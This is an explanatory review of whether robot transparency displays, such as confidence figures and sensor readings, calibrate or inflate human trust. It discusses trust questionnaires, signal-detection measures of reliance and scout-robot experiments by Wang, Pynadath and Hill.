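# Does Robot Transparency Calibrate Human Trust or Inflate It?

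## Trust, reliance and what a robot can reveal

Robot transparency means designing robots so that people can see what a robot intends, why it chose a course of action and how sure it is. In a simulation that Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) built for *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, a scout robot scans a building ahead of a human teammate and reports that it is safe. The teammate can walk straight in or put on protective gear first. Putting the gear on takes about 30 seconds, and taking it off takes about as long. A teammate who meets gunmen or toxic chemicals without the gear dies, and the team has to restart its search of the whole town.

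A teammate who hears only "safe" can't tell whether to wear the gear, because the right choice depends on how likely the robot is to be wrong about that building. Suppose a restart takes the team twenty minutes and putting on the gear takes one. Wearing the gear then saves time on average if the chance of hidden danger is above one in twenty. A robot in the simulation can add that it is 67% confident in its verdict. If that figure is accurate, the chance of danger is about one in three, and the teammate should put the gear on. Designers add such messages in the hope that people will follow the robot when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

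### Trust and reliance

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, met the same problem earlier with autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, gives their most common definition: trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter. Someone who can see through the window that the building is empty has no uncertainty and so no need to trust the scout, while someone in full armour is less vulnerable to its mistakes.

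Reliance is behavior, either accepting the robot's advice or leaving it to act. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect reliance. A teammate who trusts the scout may still put on the gear because they can't bear the thought of being wrong, and one who doubts the scout may go in without the gear because there is no time. Self-confidence may matter too. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe early work in which people used automation when they trusted it more than their own skill, and took manual control when they did not. A later study with a more highly automated system did not find this pattern.

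Researchers therefore need to measure trust and reliance separately. They usually measure trust with a questionnaire. They measure reliance by counting decisions, and Wang and colleagues call the result compliance. The two measures can give different results. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, cite an experiment in which people carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it less reliable and less trustworthy. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, treat the decision to use a robot as only a proxy for trust, because people may also use it out of habit.

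### Trust that fits the robot

Calibrated trust matches what the robot can do. Overtrust exceeds it, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. By Wagner and co-workers' definition, quoted by Ullrich and colleagues, a person overtrusts a robot when they misjudge the risk because they underestimate the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss that would follow, or both. A teammate who knows the scout's exact error rate can therefore still overtrust the scout by underestimating the harm the gunmen could do.

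The corresponding failures of behaviour are misuse, which here means accepting a robot's wrong advice, and disuse, which means rejecting its right advice. Lee and See take both terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and illustrate them with earlier kinds of automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. A single decision is weak evidence of misuse or disuse, and miscalibration shows only in the pattern over many decisions. For example, a teammate who puts on protective gear because there is a one-in-three chance of danger has chosen sensibly, even if the building turns out to be empty and the advice they rejected was right.

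A person can trust a robot highly and still overrule it often. In an invented example, the scout declares 100 buildings safe and is right about 95. All five mistakes are among the 20 unlit buildings, where its camera works poorly. A teammate who always goes in unprotected loses 100 minutes to five restarts of twenty minutes each. One who always wears the gear also loses 100 minutes, one per building. One who wears it only in the unlit buildings loses 20 minutes and has no restarts. This third teammate may well give the scout top marks on a questionnaire, with good reason, yet overrules it in one building out of five.

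Lee and See call this property specificity. Trust has functional specificity when it differs between a machine's parts and modes, and temporal specificity when it changes with the machine's ability from moment to moment. They also describe resolution, which is how finely trust separates different levels of ability. In an example from Pagliarani and colleagues, a person with poor resolution trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds in 60% or 90% of its attempts to grasp an object. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, make a similar distinction between local and global calibration. Their example is a car whose software learned mostly from highway driving. Its owner should leave it alone on the highway and watch it closely in town, but also needs some idea of its overall record, because no one can try every road in advance.

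People can know about a machine's weakness and still trust it. Lee and See report that people continue to rely on faulty automation if they know of the fault beforehand, and that a small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large constant one. For example, a person can work around a camera that always fails in the dark, but not one that fails at random.

### What a robot can reveal

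*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) gives an early list of what a robot should tell its human partners, with intent near the top. A stated goal gives people something to compare the robot's behaviour with. In one example, a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time. This makes sense if the operator knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but suggests that something has gone wrong if the operator knows that it is trying to return to base.

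Reasoning covers what the robot has observed and how it used those observations to reach a decision. The scout can report that its sensors have found traces of a dangerous chemical, or that its camera shows no gunmen. Lyons describes a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from sensors on the ground. An operator who understands this knows to take over more of the steering after learning that the ground sensors have become unreliable.

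A statement of confidence gives the robot's estimate of the probability that its verdict is correct. A statement of expected outcome describes what could happen as a result. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, for example, the scout can warn that a teammate who enters the doctor's office without gear has a 33% chance of injury. Mathematically, this may add nothing to "67% confident", but it names the harm and the action that would prevent it, so the listener doesn't have to infer them. Much of the research on unmanned vehicles sorts such content into the three levels of the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model.

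Robots can also describe their general abilities and limits. Sanneman and Shah imagine a factory robot announcing that it can lift parts of up to 10 kilograms but cannot sense a person in its workspace. The scout can disclose that its image processing misses gunmen 30% of the time. These statements are the same for every building. They can correct a person's overall level of trust, but they help with a particular building only if the person can connect the weakness to the circumstances, for instance by knowing that gunmen are the likely threat on that street. A message that changes from one decision to the next leaves less for the person to work out.

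A robot can convey all this through text, speech, a map or gauge on a screen, lights, sounds, the direction of its gaze, or movement. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish predictable motion, which follows the path an observer expects once they know the goal, from legible motion, which lets the observer work out the goal early. For example, an arm reaching for one of two neighbouring cups can swing wide at the start to show which cup it will reach, though this makes its path less predictable.

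The choice of medium also matters. Lee and See found many cases in which trust depended on surface features of a display that had no obvious link to what the machine could do. For example, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. According to *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025), verbal explanations that a robot generates with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can run long and interrupt the work, especially in a group.

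### Two expectations about the same display

Designers mostly expect a display to give people evidence of when the robot errs, so that they accept some of its advice and reject the rest. Lyons illustrates this with a rescue robot. The robot reports that the search area is mountainous and that its sensors detect signs of life less well in such terrain. Its human partner can then send a different machine or a search party, or let the robot continue and discount what it finds. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* likewise holds that transparency, together with a robot's awareness of the people around it, can turn "blind" trust into justified trust.

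A display can help people judge when to rely on a robot only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. Suppose a robot gives right advice in 80 decisions out of 100, and shows a low-confidence warning with 10% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. The warning appears 20 times, 8 times with right advice and 12 times with wrong advice, so advice that carries it is right 40% of the time. Of the 80 pieces of advice without the warning, 72 are right, or 90%. A person who pays attention to the warning has good reason to treat the two groups differently. If the warning were equally common with right and wrong advice, both groups would be right 80% of the time, and reading it carefully would not help.

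A broken robot can easily fail this condition. For example, a scout robot whose camera isn't working may still give a well-formed report that it has detected no gunmen. Sanneman and Shah accordingly separate how well a robot performs its task from how well it explains itself, and Pagliarani and colleagues insist that transparency cues themselves need calibrating. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answer questions with an AI partner, cites earlier research showing that explanations improve decisions when they show where and why the AI might fail, but can mislead when they offer plausible but incorrect reasons. An explanation that misleads leaves even an attentive reader trusting the AI too much.

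The rival expectation is that readers who do not pay attention to the display's content will take its presence as a sign of competence. They will then rely more on all the robot's advice, wrong as much as right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, explain why this might happen. Checking an explanation takes effort, and people who receive dozens of them will avoid that effort where possible. They instead form a general impression of how capable the system is and apply it to each new case. Whatever its content, an explanation adds to that impression by acting as "a general signal of competence". *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and lists the idea that explanations can calibrate trust among the false assumptions of explainable AI, the field that attaches reasons to AI output. It cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent rationales from the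 language model GPT-4 led people to defer to the model even when its recommendations were wrong.

These arguments for the competence reading are based largely on people looking at advice on a screen, and how well they carry over to robots is an open question. Someone about to enter a dangerous building has a stronger motive to check than someone grading pictures of meals. The same person may also have less time to check and more to do at once, and Lee and See report that people with other tasks detect fewer failures in automation they are supposed to monitor. Both mechanisms could operate in one person, who might read the first few messages closely and the later ones hardly at all.

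Under both expectations, a display should lead people to accept more advice from a robot that is nearly always right, either because it shows hesitant people that they have little to fear or because people take it as a sign of competence. In both cases disuse falls and the display looks like a success. The two expectations differ for a faulty robot, provided that its display registers the fault.

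| How people use the display | Nearly faultless robot | Faulty robot, right advice | Faulty robot, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence about errors | Accept more | Accept as much or more | Accept less |
| As a sign of competence | Accept more | Accept more | Accept more |

A robot that admits to doubt may strike people as generally incompetent, and they may then reject its right advice along with its wrong advice. Misuse would fall, but only because people had become warier of everything the robot told them. To distinguish this wariness from better judgement, an experimenter has to let the robot make mistakes and count how often people accept right and wrong advice separately. The experimenter can then use those counts to calculate sensitivity, which is how well people tell right advice from wrong, and response bias, which is their general tendency to accept or reject advice.

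## How experiments separate better judgement from more agreement

In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to match people's trust to what a machine could do. Only 18 compared people's behaviour with ideal behaviour. The most common method was to check whether people rated a reliable system as more trustworthy than an unreliable one.

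### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire, published in a journal in 2000, is based on *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust, such as "the system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "the system is deceptive". Jian's team found that people who agreed with one kind mostly disagreed with the other, so they treated trust and distrust as two ends of a single scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12.

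Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the practice of averaging answers to Jian's trust questionnaire into one score. Their 1,485 participants watched both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI at work. A single scale fitted the answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only with separate scores for trust and distrust. A single average can't distinguish a display that makes people less suspicious from one that makes them more confident. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the questionnaire also leans towards favourable answers. An average of five out of seven is therefore poor evidence of overtrust. The expert review in *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of human-robot interaction questionnaires, notes that Jian's team tested single words and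 did not report how it turned them into the statements people now rate.

Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI, published in 2016, was designed to measure trust in robots. People estimate what percentage of the time the robot will function successfully, have errors, follow directions and so on, using either 40 items or a short version of 14. HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists "provide feedback", "provide appropriate information" and "communicate with people" among the items in the short version. This is a problem for transparency research because a robot with a display does more of all three by definition. If a display raises people's answers to these three items by 40 percentage points each and changes no other answers, the average of the 14 items rises by almost nine points, even though people don't expect the robot to make fewer errors.

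The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) has a similar weakness. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe how 92 people sorted 41 trust-related words into groups that seemed natural to them. Five groups emerged and became subscales of four items each: reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the items of the transparent subscale as "transparent", "genuine", "sincere" and "candid". If a robot shows its confidence, people may well rate it higher on these four words even if they think it no more accurate than before. Researchers can try to avoid this by reporting the reliable and competent subscales on their own, but scores on the subscales often correlate above 0.5, so admiration for a robot's candour may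 still affect ratings of its competence.

Some people also find the words meaningless when applied to a machine. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, described a fire-evacuation robot to 78 people and let them mark items as not applicable. Participants given the sincere and ethical items from an earlier MDMT marked about a third of those items as not applicable to any robot. Some said they gave high marks for honesty because a robot can't lie, while others said they gave low marks because it has no feelings. In a second experiment with 126 people, removing the "not applicable" option hardly changed overall scores, but people chose "neither disagree nor agree" more often for the items that others had called inapplicable. An average near the middle of the scale may therefore reflect moderate trust or puzzlement at the question.

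A questionnaire at the end of a session also reduces the session to one score. Wischnewski and colleagues cite early work in which the most recent events affected trust most, so a robot that fails in its last mission may score worse than one that fails just as often at the start. Some researchers instead ask for a rating after every decision, with one question or a slider. Unlike a final score, repeated ratings can show whether trust dips when the advice is wrong. But they interrupt the work, and a single question such as "do you trust the robot?" is vague. Malle and Ullman suggest that one question may be enough if it names the robot's task.

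Different measures taken from the same people can give conflicting results. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports an experiment in which people worked with a partner introduced as an AI, a robot or a human. The robot had a higher average reliance rate than the human (28% against 22%) and a higher score on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (3.87 against 3.31), but a lower rating for trust during the task (3.30 against 3.66). With only 33 or 34 people in each group, differences of this size could be due to chance. Still, a researcher who had collected only one of these measures could have ranked either partner higher, depending on the measure.

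### Why a higher trust score is not calibration

Suppose a display raises average trust from 4.6 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. The change is probably an improvement if the robot is right 95% of the time and people had doubted it, but it may be dangerous if the robot is right only 60% of the time. Calibration is how well trust matches the robot's reliability, and the score measures only trust. For this reason, Wischnewski and colleagues excluded from their survey studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation.

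Comparing trust ratings of a good robot and a bad one tests whether people rank the robots correctly, but not whether they trust each one the right amount. People might expect a robot that is right 60% of the time to be right 85% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time to be right 95% of the time. They would have ranked the robots correctly but would overtrust both. Some researchers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability across several levels of reliability, but this correlation is perfect even if people overestimate every robot by exactly 20 percentage points. It may also be high for a person who overreacts, with trust that collapses after a small drop in reliability.

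Researchers can directly measure the gap between trust and performance if they use comparable scales for both. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK each judge 15 outputs from an AI that classified skin lesions, and compared their ratings with the AI's actual performance. Of the introductions people received, only a warning that small image distortions could change the AI's output reliably affected the calibration of their case-by-case ratings. The set of cases a person saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. If one group sees more errors than another, an experiment can therefore find a difference in calibration that has little to do with the display. People also struggled to separate their trust in an output from their estimate of its accuracy, so it is doubtful that the two ratings measured different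 things.

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes cut-offs for interpreting scores on another trust questionnaire. Beltrão and colleagues regard moderate to high trust as healthy and "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. They set the cut-offs by matching 938 people's scores with those people's own descriptions of how much they trusted facial recognition and biometric payment, which they had seen in short videos. The cut-offs help a researcher describe a score in words. But complete trust in a nearly perfect system is not a mistake, and the surveys did not measure how well either system worked.

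### Acceptance, takeovers and neglect

Measuring behaviour avoids the ambiguity of words such as "sincere". The simplest behavioural measure is the acceptance rate, the share of advice that people follow. It counts right and wrong advice alike, and it includes cases where the person would have reached the same conclusion without the robot. Suppose a person and a robot independently agree about 80 buildings out of 100, and the person then adopts the robot's conclusion on 5 of the other 20. The acceptance rate is 85%, although the robot has changed only five decisions.

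When a robot acts by itself, as a self-driving car does, researchers can count how often a person takes over. In eleven of the studies surveyed by Wischnewski and colleagues, people responded to a vehicle's request to take over. Their response may show only that they heard the request. When people take over unprompted, the count includes both timely rescues and needless interference, and to tell them apart, an experimenter has to know what the vehicle would have done next. The absence of a takeover also reveals little about trust, because the driver may have watched the road closely and seen no reason to act, or may not have been watching at all.

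Neglect tolerance is the time a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Researchers can compare it with how long people actually leave the robot alone. If a robot can safely run unattended for two minutes, an operator who checks it every ten seconds may undertrust it, and one who leaves it for five minutes may overtrust it. Unlike a trust score, this comparison accounts for the robot's ability. But an operator with six robots will leave each one alone for longer than an operator with one robot, regardless of how much either operator trusts them.

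The same problem affects measures that compare reliance with an ideal amount. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The experimenters knew how reliable the aid was and how they would reward speed and accuracy, so they could work out how many images a person should delegate. In one illustration, delegating 18 would count as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. But a person might delegate 18 out of laziness rather than trust, and someone who delegates the ideal number may still pick the wrong images.

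### Sensitivity and bias

To find out whether people pick the right advice to follow, an experimenter needs two proportions. Let H be the share of right advice that people accept (the hit rate) and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. The share of wrong advice that they reject, the correct rejection rate, is then 1 − F. Sensitivity and response bias are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

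Here z converts a proportion to a standard normal score. The score is the point on a bell curve below which that proportion of values falls, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, one of 0.84 becomes about 1, and one of 0.16 becomes about −1.

The formulas come from signal detection theory, which assumes that each piece of advice leaves a person with an impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to leave a better impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap, and the person accepts whatever passes some cut-off. Suppose both kinds of impression follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +d′/2 for right advice and −d′/2 for wrong advice, and the cut-off is at c. The share of right advice above the cut-off then gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of wrong advice gives z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from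 the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c. A d′ of zero means people accept right and wrong advice equally often, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting.

In a hypothetical experiment, a robot gives 75 right and 25 wrong recommendations, and people who reject a wrong one always make the right choice. With no display, people accept 60 of the right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones, so H is 0.80 and F is 0.40. Their z scores are 0.842 and −0.253, which give a d′ of about 1.10 and a c of about −0.29. The experimenter then tries two displays.

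| | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 75 | 60 | 69 | 69 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 25 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| All advice accepted, of 100 | 70 | 74 | 84 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 75 | 89 | 79 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 2.25 | 1.15 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.83 |
| Total cost if misuse costs 5 and disuse costs 1 | 65 | 31 | 81 |

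Both displays raise accuracy, but only display A makes people much better at telling right advice from wrong. They lean towards acceptance about as much as before. Display B hardly improves their judgement, though an experimenter who looked only at acceptance would conclude that it worked better. If people with no display kept their original sensitivity and moved their cut-off to −0.83, they would make about 78.4 correct decisions. So more than three of the four correct decisions that B adds come from agreeing more often. Agreeing more often raises accuracy here because the robot is usually right. A person who accepted everything would make 75 correct decisions, as many as people without a display.

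Display B's gain turns into a loss when wrong advice is dangerous. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation does 5 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 1. Without a display, misuse does 10 × 5 units of harm and disuse does 15 × 1, for a total of 65. Display A cuts the total to 31. Display B raises it to 81, which is more than the 75 that would result from rejecting every recommendation. People are better off with no display than with B whenever accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

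A strong leaning towards acceptance is not a fault in itself. In the model above, the cut-off that minimises total cost is:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(share of wrong advice × cost of misuse) / (share of right advice × cost of disuse)]

For people with display B, the best cut-off is about −0.95 if both errors are equally harmful, so their actual cut-off of −0.83 is nearly ideal. If misuse is five times as harmful as the other error, the best cut-off is about +0.44, and they accept far too readily. An experimenter has to know how harmful each error is before calling a shift in c overtrust.

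A rise in d′ can also mislead, because it may come entirely from people accepting more right advice. If a display raised H from 0.80 to 0.92 and left F at 0.40, d′ would rise from 1.10 to 1.66, but people would accept as much wrong advice as before. This pattern appeared in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), in which 131 students decided whether to accept recommendations that were right 75% of the time. When the recommendations came with more of the reasoning and the predicted outcomes, the students reported more trust, accepted more right advice and had a higher d′. They also leaned further towards agreement, and their correct rejection rate did not change, so they were no better protected from the aid's mistakes. Studies that report d′ therefore need to report H and F as well.

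Experimenters also need many wrong recommendations, which good robots seldom give. If a person accepts none of them, F is zero and z(F) is minus infinity. The usual remedy, which the 2024 experiment also used, is to replace zero with 0.5/n, where n is the number of wrong recommendations. For someone with a hit rate of 0.92 who rejects all the wrong recommendations, d′ is then about 3.5 if there were 25 of them but only 2.7 if there were five. An experiment in which the robot fails once can't measure an individual's sensitivity.

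### Reliance as a decision problem

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the costs into the measure from the start. They count only the cases in which a person's own judgement differs from the AI's, and define reliance as the probability of following the AI in those cases:

γ = Pr[a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>]

Here a is the final decision, y<sup>AI</sup> the AI's recommendation and y<sup>H</sup> the person's own judgement beforehand. This removes the agreement that owes nothing to the machine. They then compare people's actual score, B, with three scores that an ideally rational person could reach on the same cases. R₀ is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. R is the score from choosing the likelier source in every case. R<sup>m</sup> is the best score possible for someone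 who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The shortfall then splits into two parts, both expressed as a fraction of R − R₀, the most that combining the two sources could add:

Reliance loss = (R − R<sup>m</sup>) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (R<sup>m</sup> − B) / (R − R₀)

For example, a person and a robot disagree about 40 buildings, 20 seen in clear weather and 20 in fog. The robot is right about 18 of the clear cases and 6 of the foggy ones, and the person is right about the rest. Always following the robot gives 24 correct decisions (R₀). Following it in clear weather and overruling it in fog gives 32 (R). A person who follows it in all the clear cases and a random half of the foggy ones can expect 28, losing half of the possible gain by relying on the robot too often. A person who follows it in a random half of each group relies on it the right number of times,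 20, but can expect only 20 correct decisions. All of that loss is discrimination loss, which advice to trust the robot more or less would not remove.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations had improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues also found that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but the resulting loss in performance (reliance loss) was very small. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions (discrimination loss), and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind. In another reanalysis, of people trying to spot fake hotel reviews, discrimination loss was smaller when people were told the AI's accuracy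 than when they were shown a heatmap of the words behind its verdict. Reliance loss was similar for both.

The method requires people to answer before they see the advice. This works better for exam questions and hotel reviews than for a building that only the robot has entered, because its teammate may have no opinion about what is inside. Researchers can calculate sensitivity and bias without a prior answer, as long as they record which advice was right, so these measures suit more robot experiments. The two approaches overlap, since discrimination loss corresponds roughly to poor sensitivity and reliance loss to a badly placed cut-off.

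### What calibration measures capture

Counting people's decisions, however carefully, doesn't show whether their trust has changed. Scharowski and colleagues argue that a study that measures only reliance has not measured trust, because trust is an attitude. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers distinguish trust calibration from appropriate reliance but measure them in largely the same way. Experimenters typically vary how trustworthy an AI is, count how often people follow it, and draw conclusions about both concepts.

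People using display A may have learned when the robot tends to fail and trusted it less on those occasions. Or the display may have shown them enough of the robot's data to check each recommendation themselves, so they needed to trust it less. Both explanations would produce the same H and F, but if people had no time to check, only those who had learned when the robot fails could still tell when to overrule it. An experimenter could separate the two by asking people to rate their trust before each decision, or by removing the display later and seeing whether they still made good choices.

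Benk and Sokol also question whether "right advice" is always a meaningful category. They give the example of a hiker in fog who asks an AI which of two paths to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but the hiker who follows it finds no shelter from a storm, slips and is injured. By the usual measures, this counts as a success. They argue that calibration suits problems with known options and outcomes, and they criticise Guo and colleagues on the same grounds, because their ideal decision-maker needs all of these settled in advance. Most robot experiments meet this condition because the experimenter builds the task and decides, for example, whether a simulated building contains gunmen. In a real search, the scout could be right that a building is safe when the team had no need to enter it.

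## A scout robot that explains its danger reports

For their 2016 experiment, Wang and colleagues analysed data from 140 adults in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person went on three simulated missions with the same robot and searched eight buildings per mission. Some people had a robot that was always right, while others had one whose broken camera couldn't detect gunmen. The robot with the broken camera sometimes called a building safe when a gunman was inside, but it never raised a false alarm. People learned whether the robot's advice was right when they entered the building.

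The robot gave some people only its verdict and gave others a confidence figure as well, such as 78%. For the rest, it added the readings of its three sensors: a camera, a microphone, and a detector for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It might report that it had found no such weapons, that the camera showed no gunmen and that the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

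The robot uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. The model contains the possible states of a building, the probability of each sensor reading in each state, and a value for each outcome, such as an injured teammate or lost time. The robot updates the probability of danger from its readings, then compares the expected results of calling the building safe or dangerous and gives the verdict with the better one. It produces each message by filling the blanks in a stock sentence with part of this model. The confidence figure is the probability that the verdict is true, and the sensor message lists the readings that led to the verdict.

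An invented example shows why confidence falls when the sensors conflict. Suppose one building in five holds gunmen, so the odds of danger are 1 to 4. The robot believes that its camera misses gunmen 10% of the time and never sees any in an empty building. A clear picture is then a tenth as likely in an occupied building as in an empty one. The microphone picks up suspicious talk, which the robot expects in 80% of occupied buildings and 4% of empty ones, so this reading is 20 times as likely if gunmen are inside. The robot multiplies:

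odds of danger = 1/4 × 1/10 × 20 = 1/2

The chance of danger is one in three, and the robot reports with 67% confidence that the building is safe. If the microphone had picked up friendly talk instead, the robot's confidence would have been above 99%.

The robot can't detect that its camera is broken, so it gives the clear picture too much weight and reports too much confidence. The confidence figure can still serve as a warning, because the working microphone lowers it in the buildings where the camera has failed. *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) lists the figures for one mission in a later version of the experiment. The robot was 63% confident in each of its three wrong verdicts and between 86% and 97% confident in its twelve right ones. Although 63% was far too high a probability for three verdicts that were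 all wrong, the confidence figures perfectly separated the wrong verdicts from the right ones in that mission.

### Results with the broken camera

Both kinds of explanation greatly improved results with the faulty robot. The first five rows of the table are the averages that Wang's team published, and the last four are estimates derived from them.

| Faulty robot | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
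|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Felt understanding of its decisions (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Advice followed (compliance) | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Right advice accepted (H) | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | 57% | 28% | 34% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
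| Response bias (c) | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The difference was statistically significant for every published measure except compliance. With the faultless robot, the type of message made no significant difference to any measure. People who received confidence figures gave the faulty robot an average trust score of 6.15, almost the same as the 6.18 for the faultless one, which looks like overtrust if we consider only the questionnaire.

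People's decisions suggest otherwise. Wang's team reported an error rate of 16.7% without saying which robot it described, but it must be the faulty one, because the other made no errors. The faulty robot was therefore wrong about 4 of 24 buildings, and a person who always followed it would have been right 83.3% of the time. People given either explanation did better than 83.3%, which they couldn't have done just by agreeing with the robot more often. People given only the verdict scored 11 points below it. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) gives the faulty robot's accuracy as 80%, but both comparisons hold at that figure too.

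If one-sixth of the advice was wrong, the published averages are enough to estimate how often people accepted each kind. Following right advice raises both compliance and correct decisions, while following wrong advice raises compliance and lowers correct decisions. It follows that:

F = 0.5 + 3 × (compliance − correct decisions)

H = 0.6 × (compliance + correct decisions) − 0.1

By this estimate, confidence figures halved the acceptance of wrong advice and raised the acceptance of right advice. Sensitivity (d′) rose steeply, while response bias (c) hardly changed. Both measures are rough because they come from group averages rather than each person's choices, but the change in d′ is far too large for that to matter much.

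### An explanation that changed nothing

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), by the same team, covers 202 people and tests another message. This robot reported what its weapons detector and camera had found, but not what its microphone had. With the faulty robot, average trust was 4.28, people made 74.0% of decisions correctly, and 43.0% of missions succeeded. None of these figures differed significantly from those for the verdict alone.

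The message failed because it was the same whether or not gunmen were inside, since the broken camera never showed any and the detector didn't react to them. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) had described the difficulty after a pilot with 121 people. Those who received this message from the faulty robot felt they understood its decisions better (5.0 against 4.2), but they didn't trust it more or complete more missions. Someone who worked out that the camera was broken still had to decide whether to put on gear when the robot called a building safe. Wearing it every time would have been safest, but they didn't have time.

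The messages that raised trust were the ones that helped people choose. This is good evidence that people don't simply take an explanation as a sign of competence. A detailed report from two sensors makes the robot look at least as competent as a single percentage does, yet only the percentage raised trust.

An older experiment had a different result. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of people working with automated aids. According to Wang's team, people were told why the aid might make mistakes before they used it, and then trusted it more even though it was unreliable. Wang's team call this explanation an excuse. It was the same for every decision, so it could make errors seem forgivable without helping people predict them. The two-sensor message was nearly as uninformative about gunmen but didn't raise trust, perhaps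 because people in the scout simulation had to restart the mission after each mistake.

Two features of the 2016 design may have exaggerated the benefit of the successful messages. The team ran the experiment in two rounds. The people who received only the verdict were in the first round, and those who received confidence figures or three sensor readings were in the second, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, everyone who dropped out or skipped questions was in a group that received explanations. The second round had places for 100 people, but the analysis includes only 81. If the people who left disliked reading the messages, those who stayed were unusually careful.

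### Cadets who worked with both kinds of robot

A 2018 follow-up by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, *Is It My Looks?*, avoids the problem of unlike groups by giving the same people both kinds of message. In it, 61 cadets at a US military college went on eight missions of 15 buildings each, believing they had a new robot each time. All the robots had the same fault and were right about 12 of the 15 buildings, but only half gave confidence figures.

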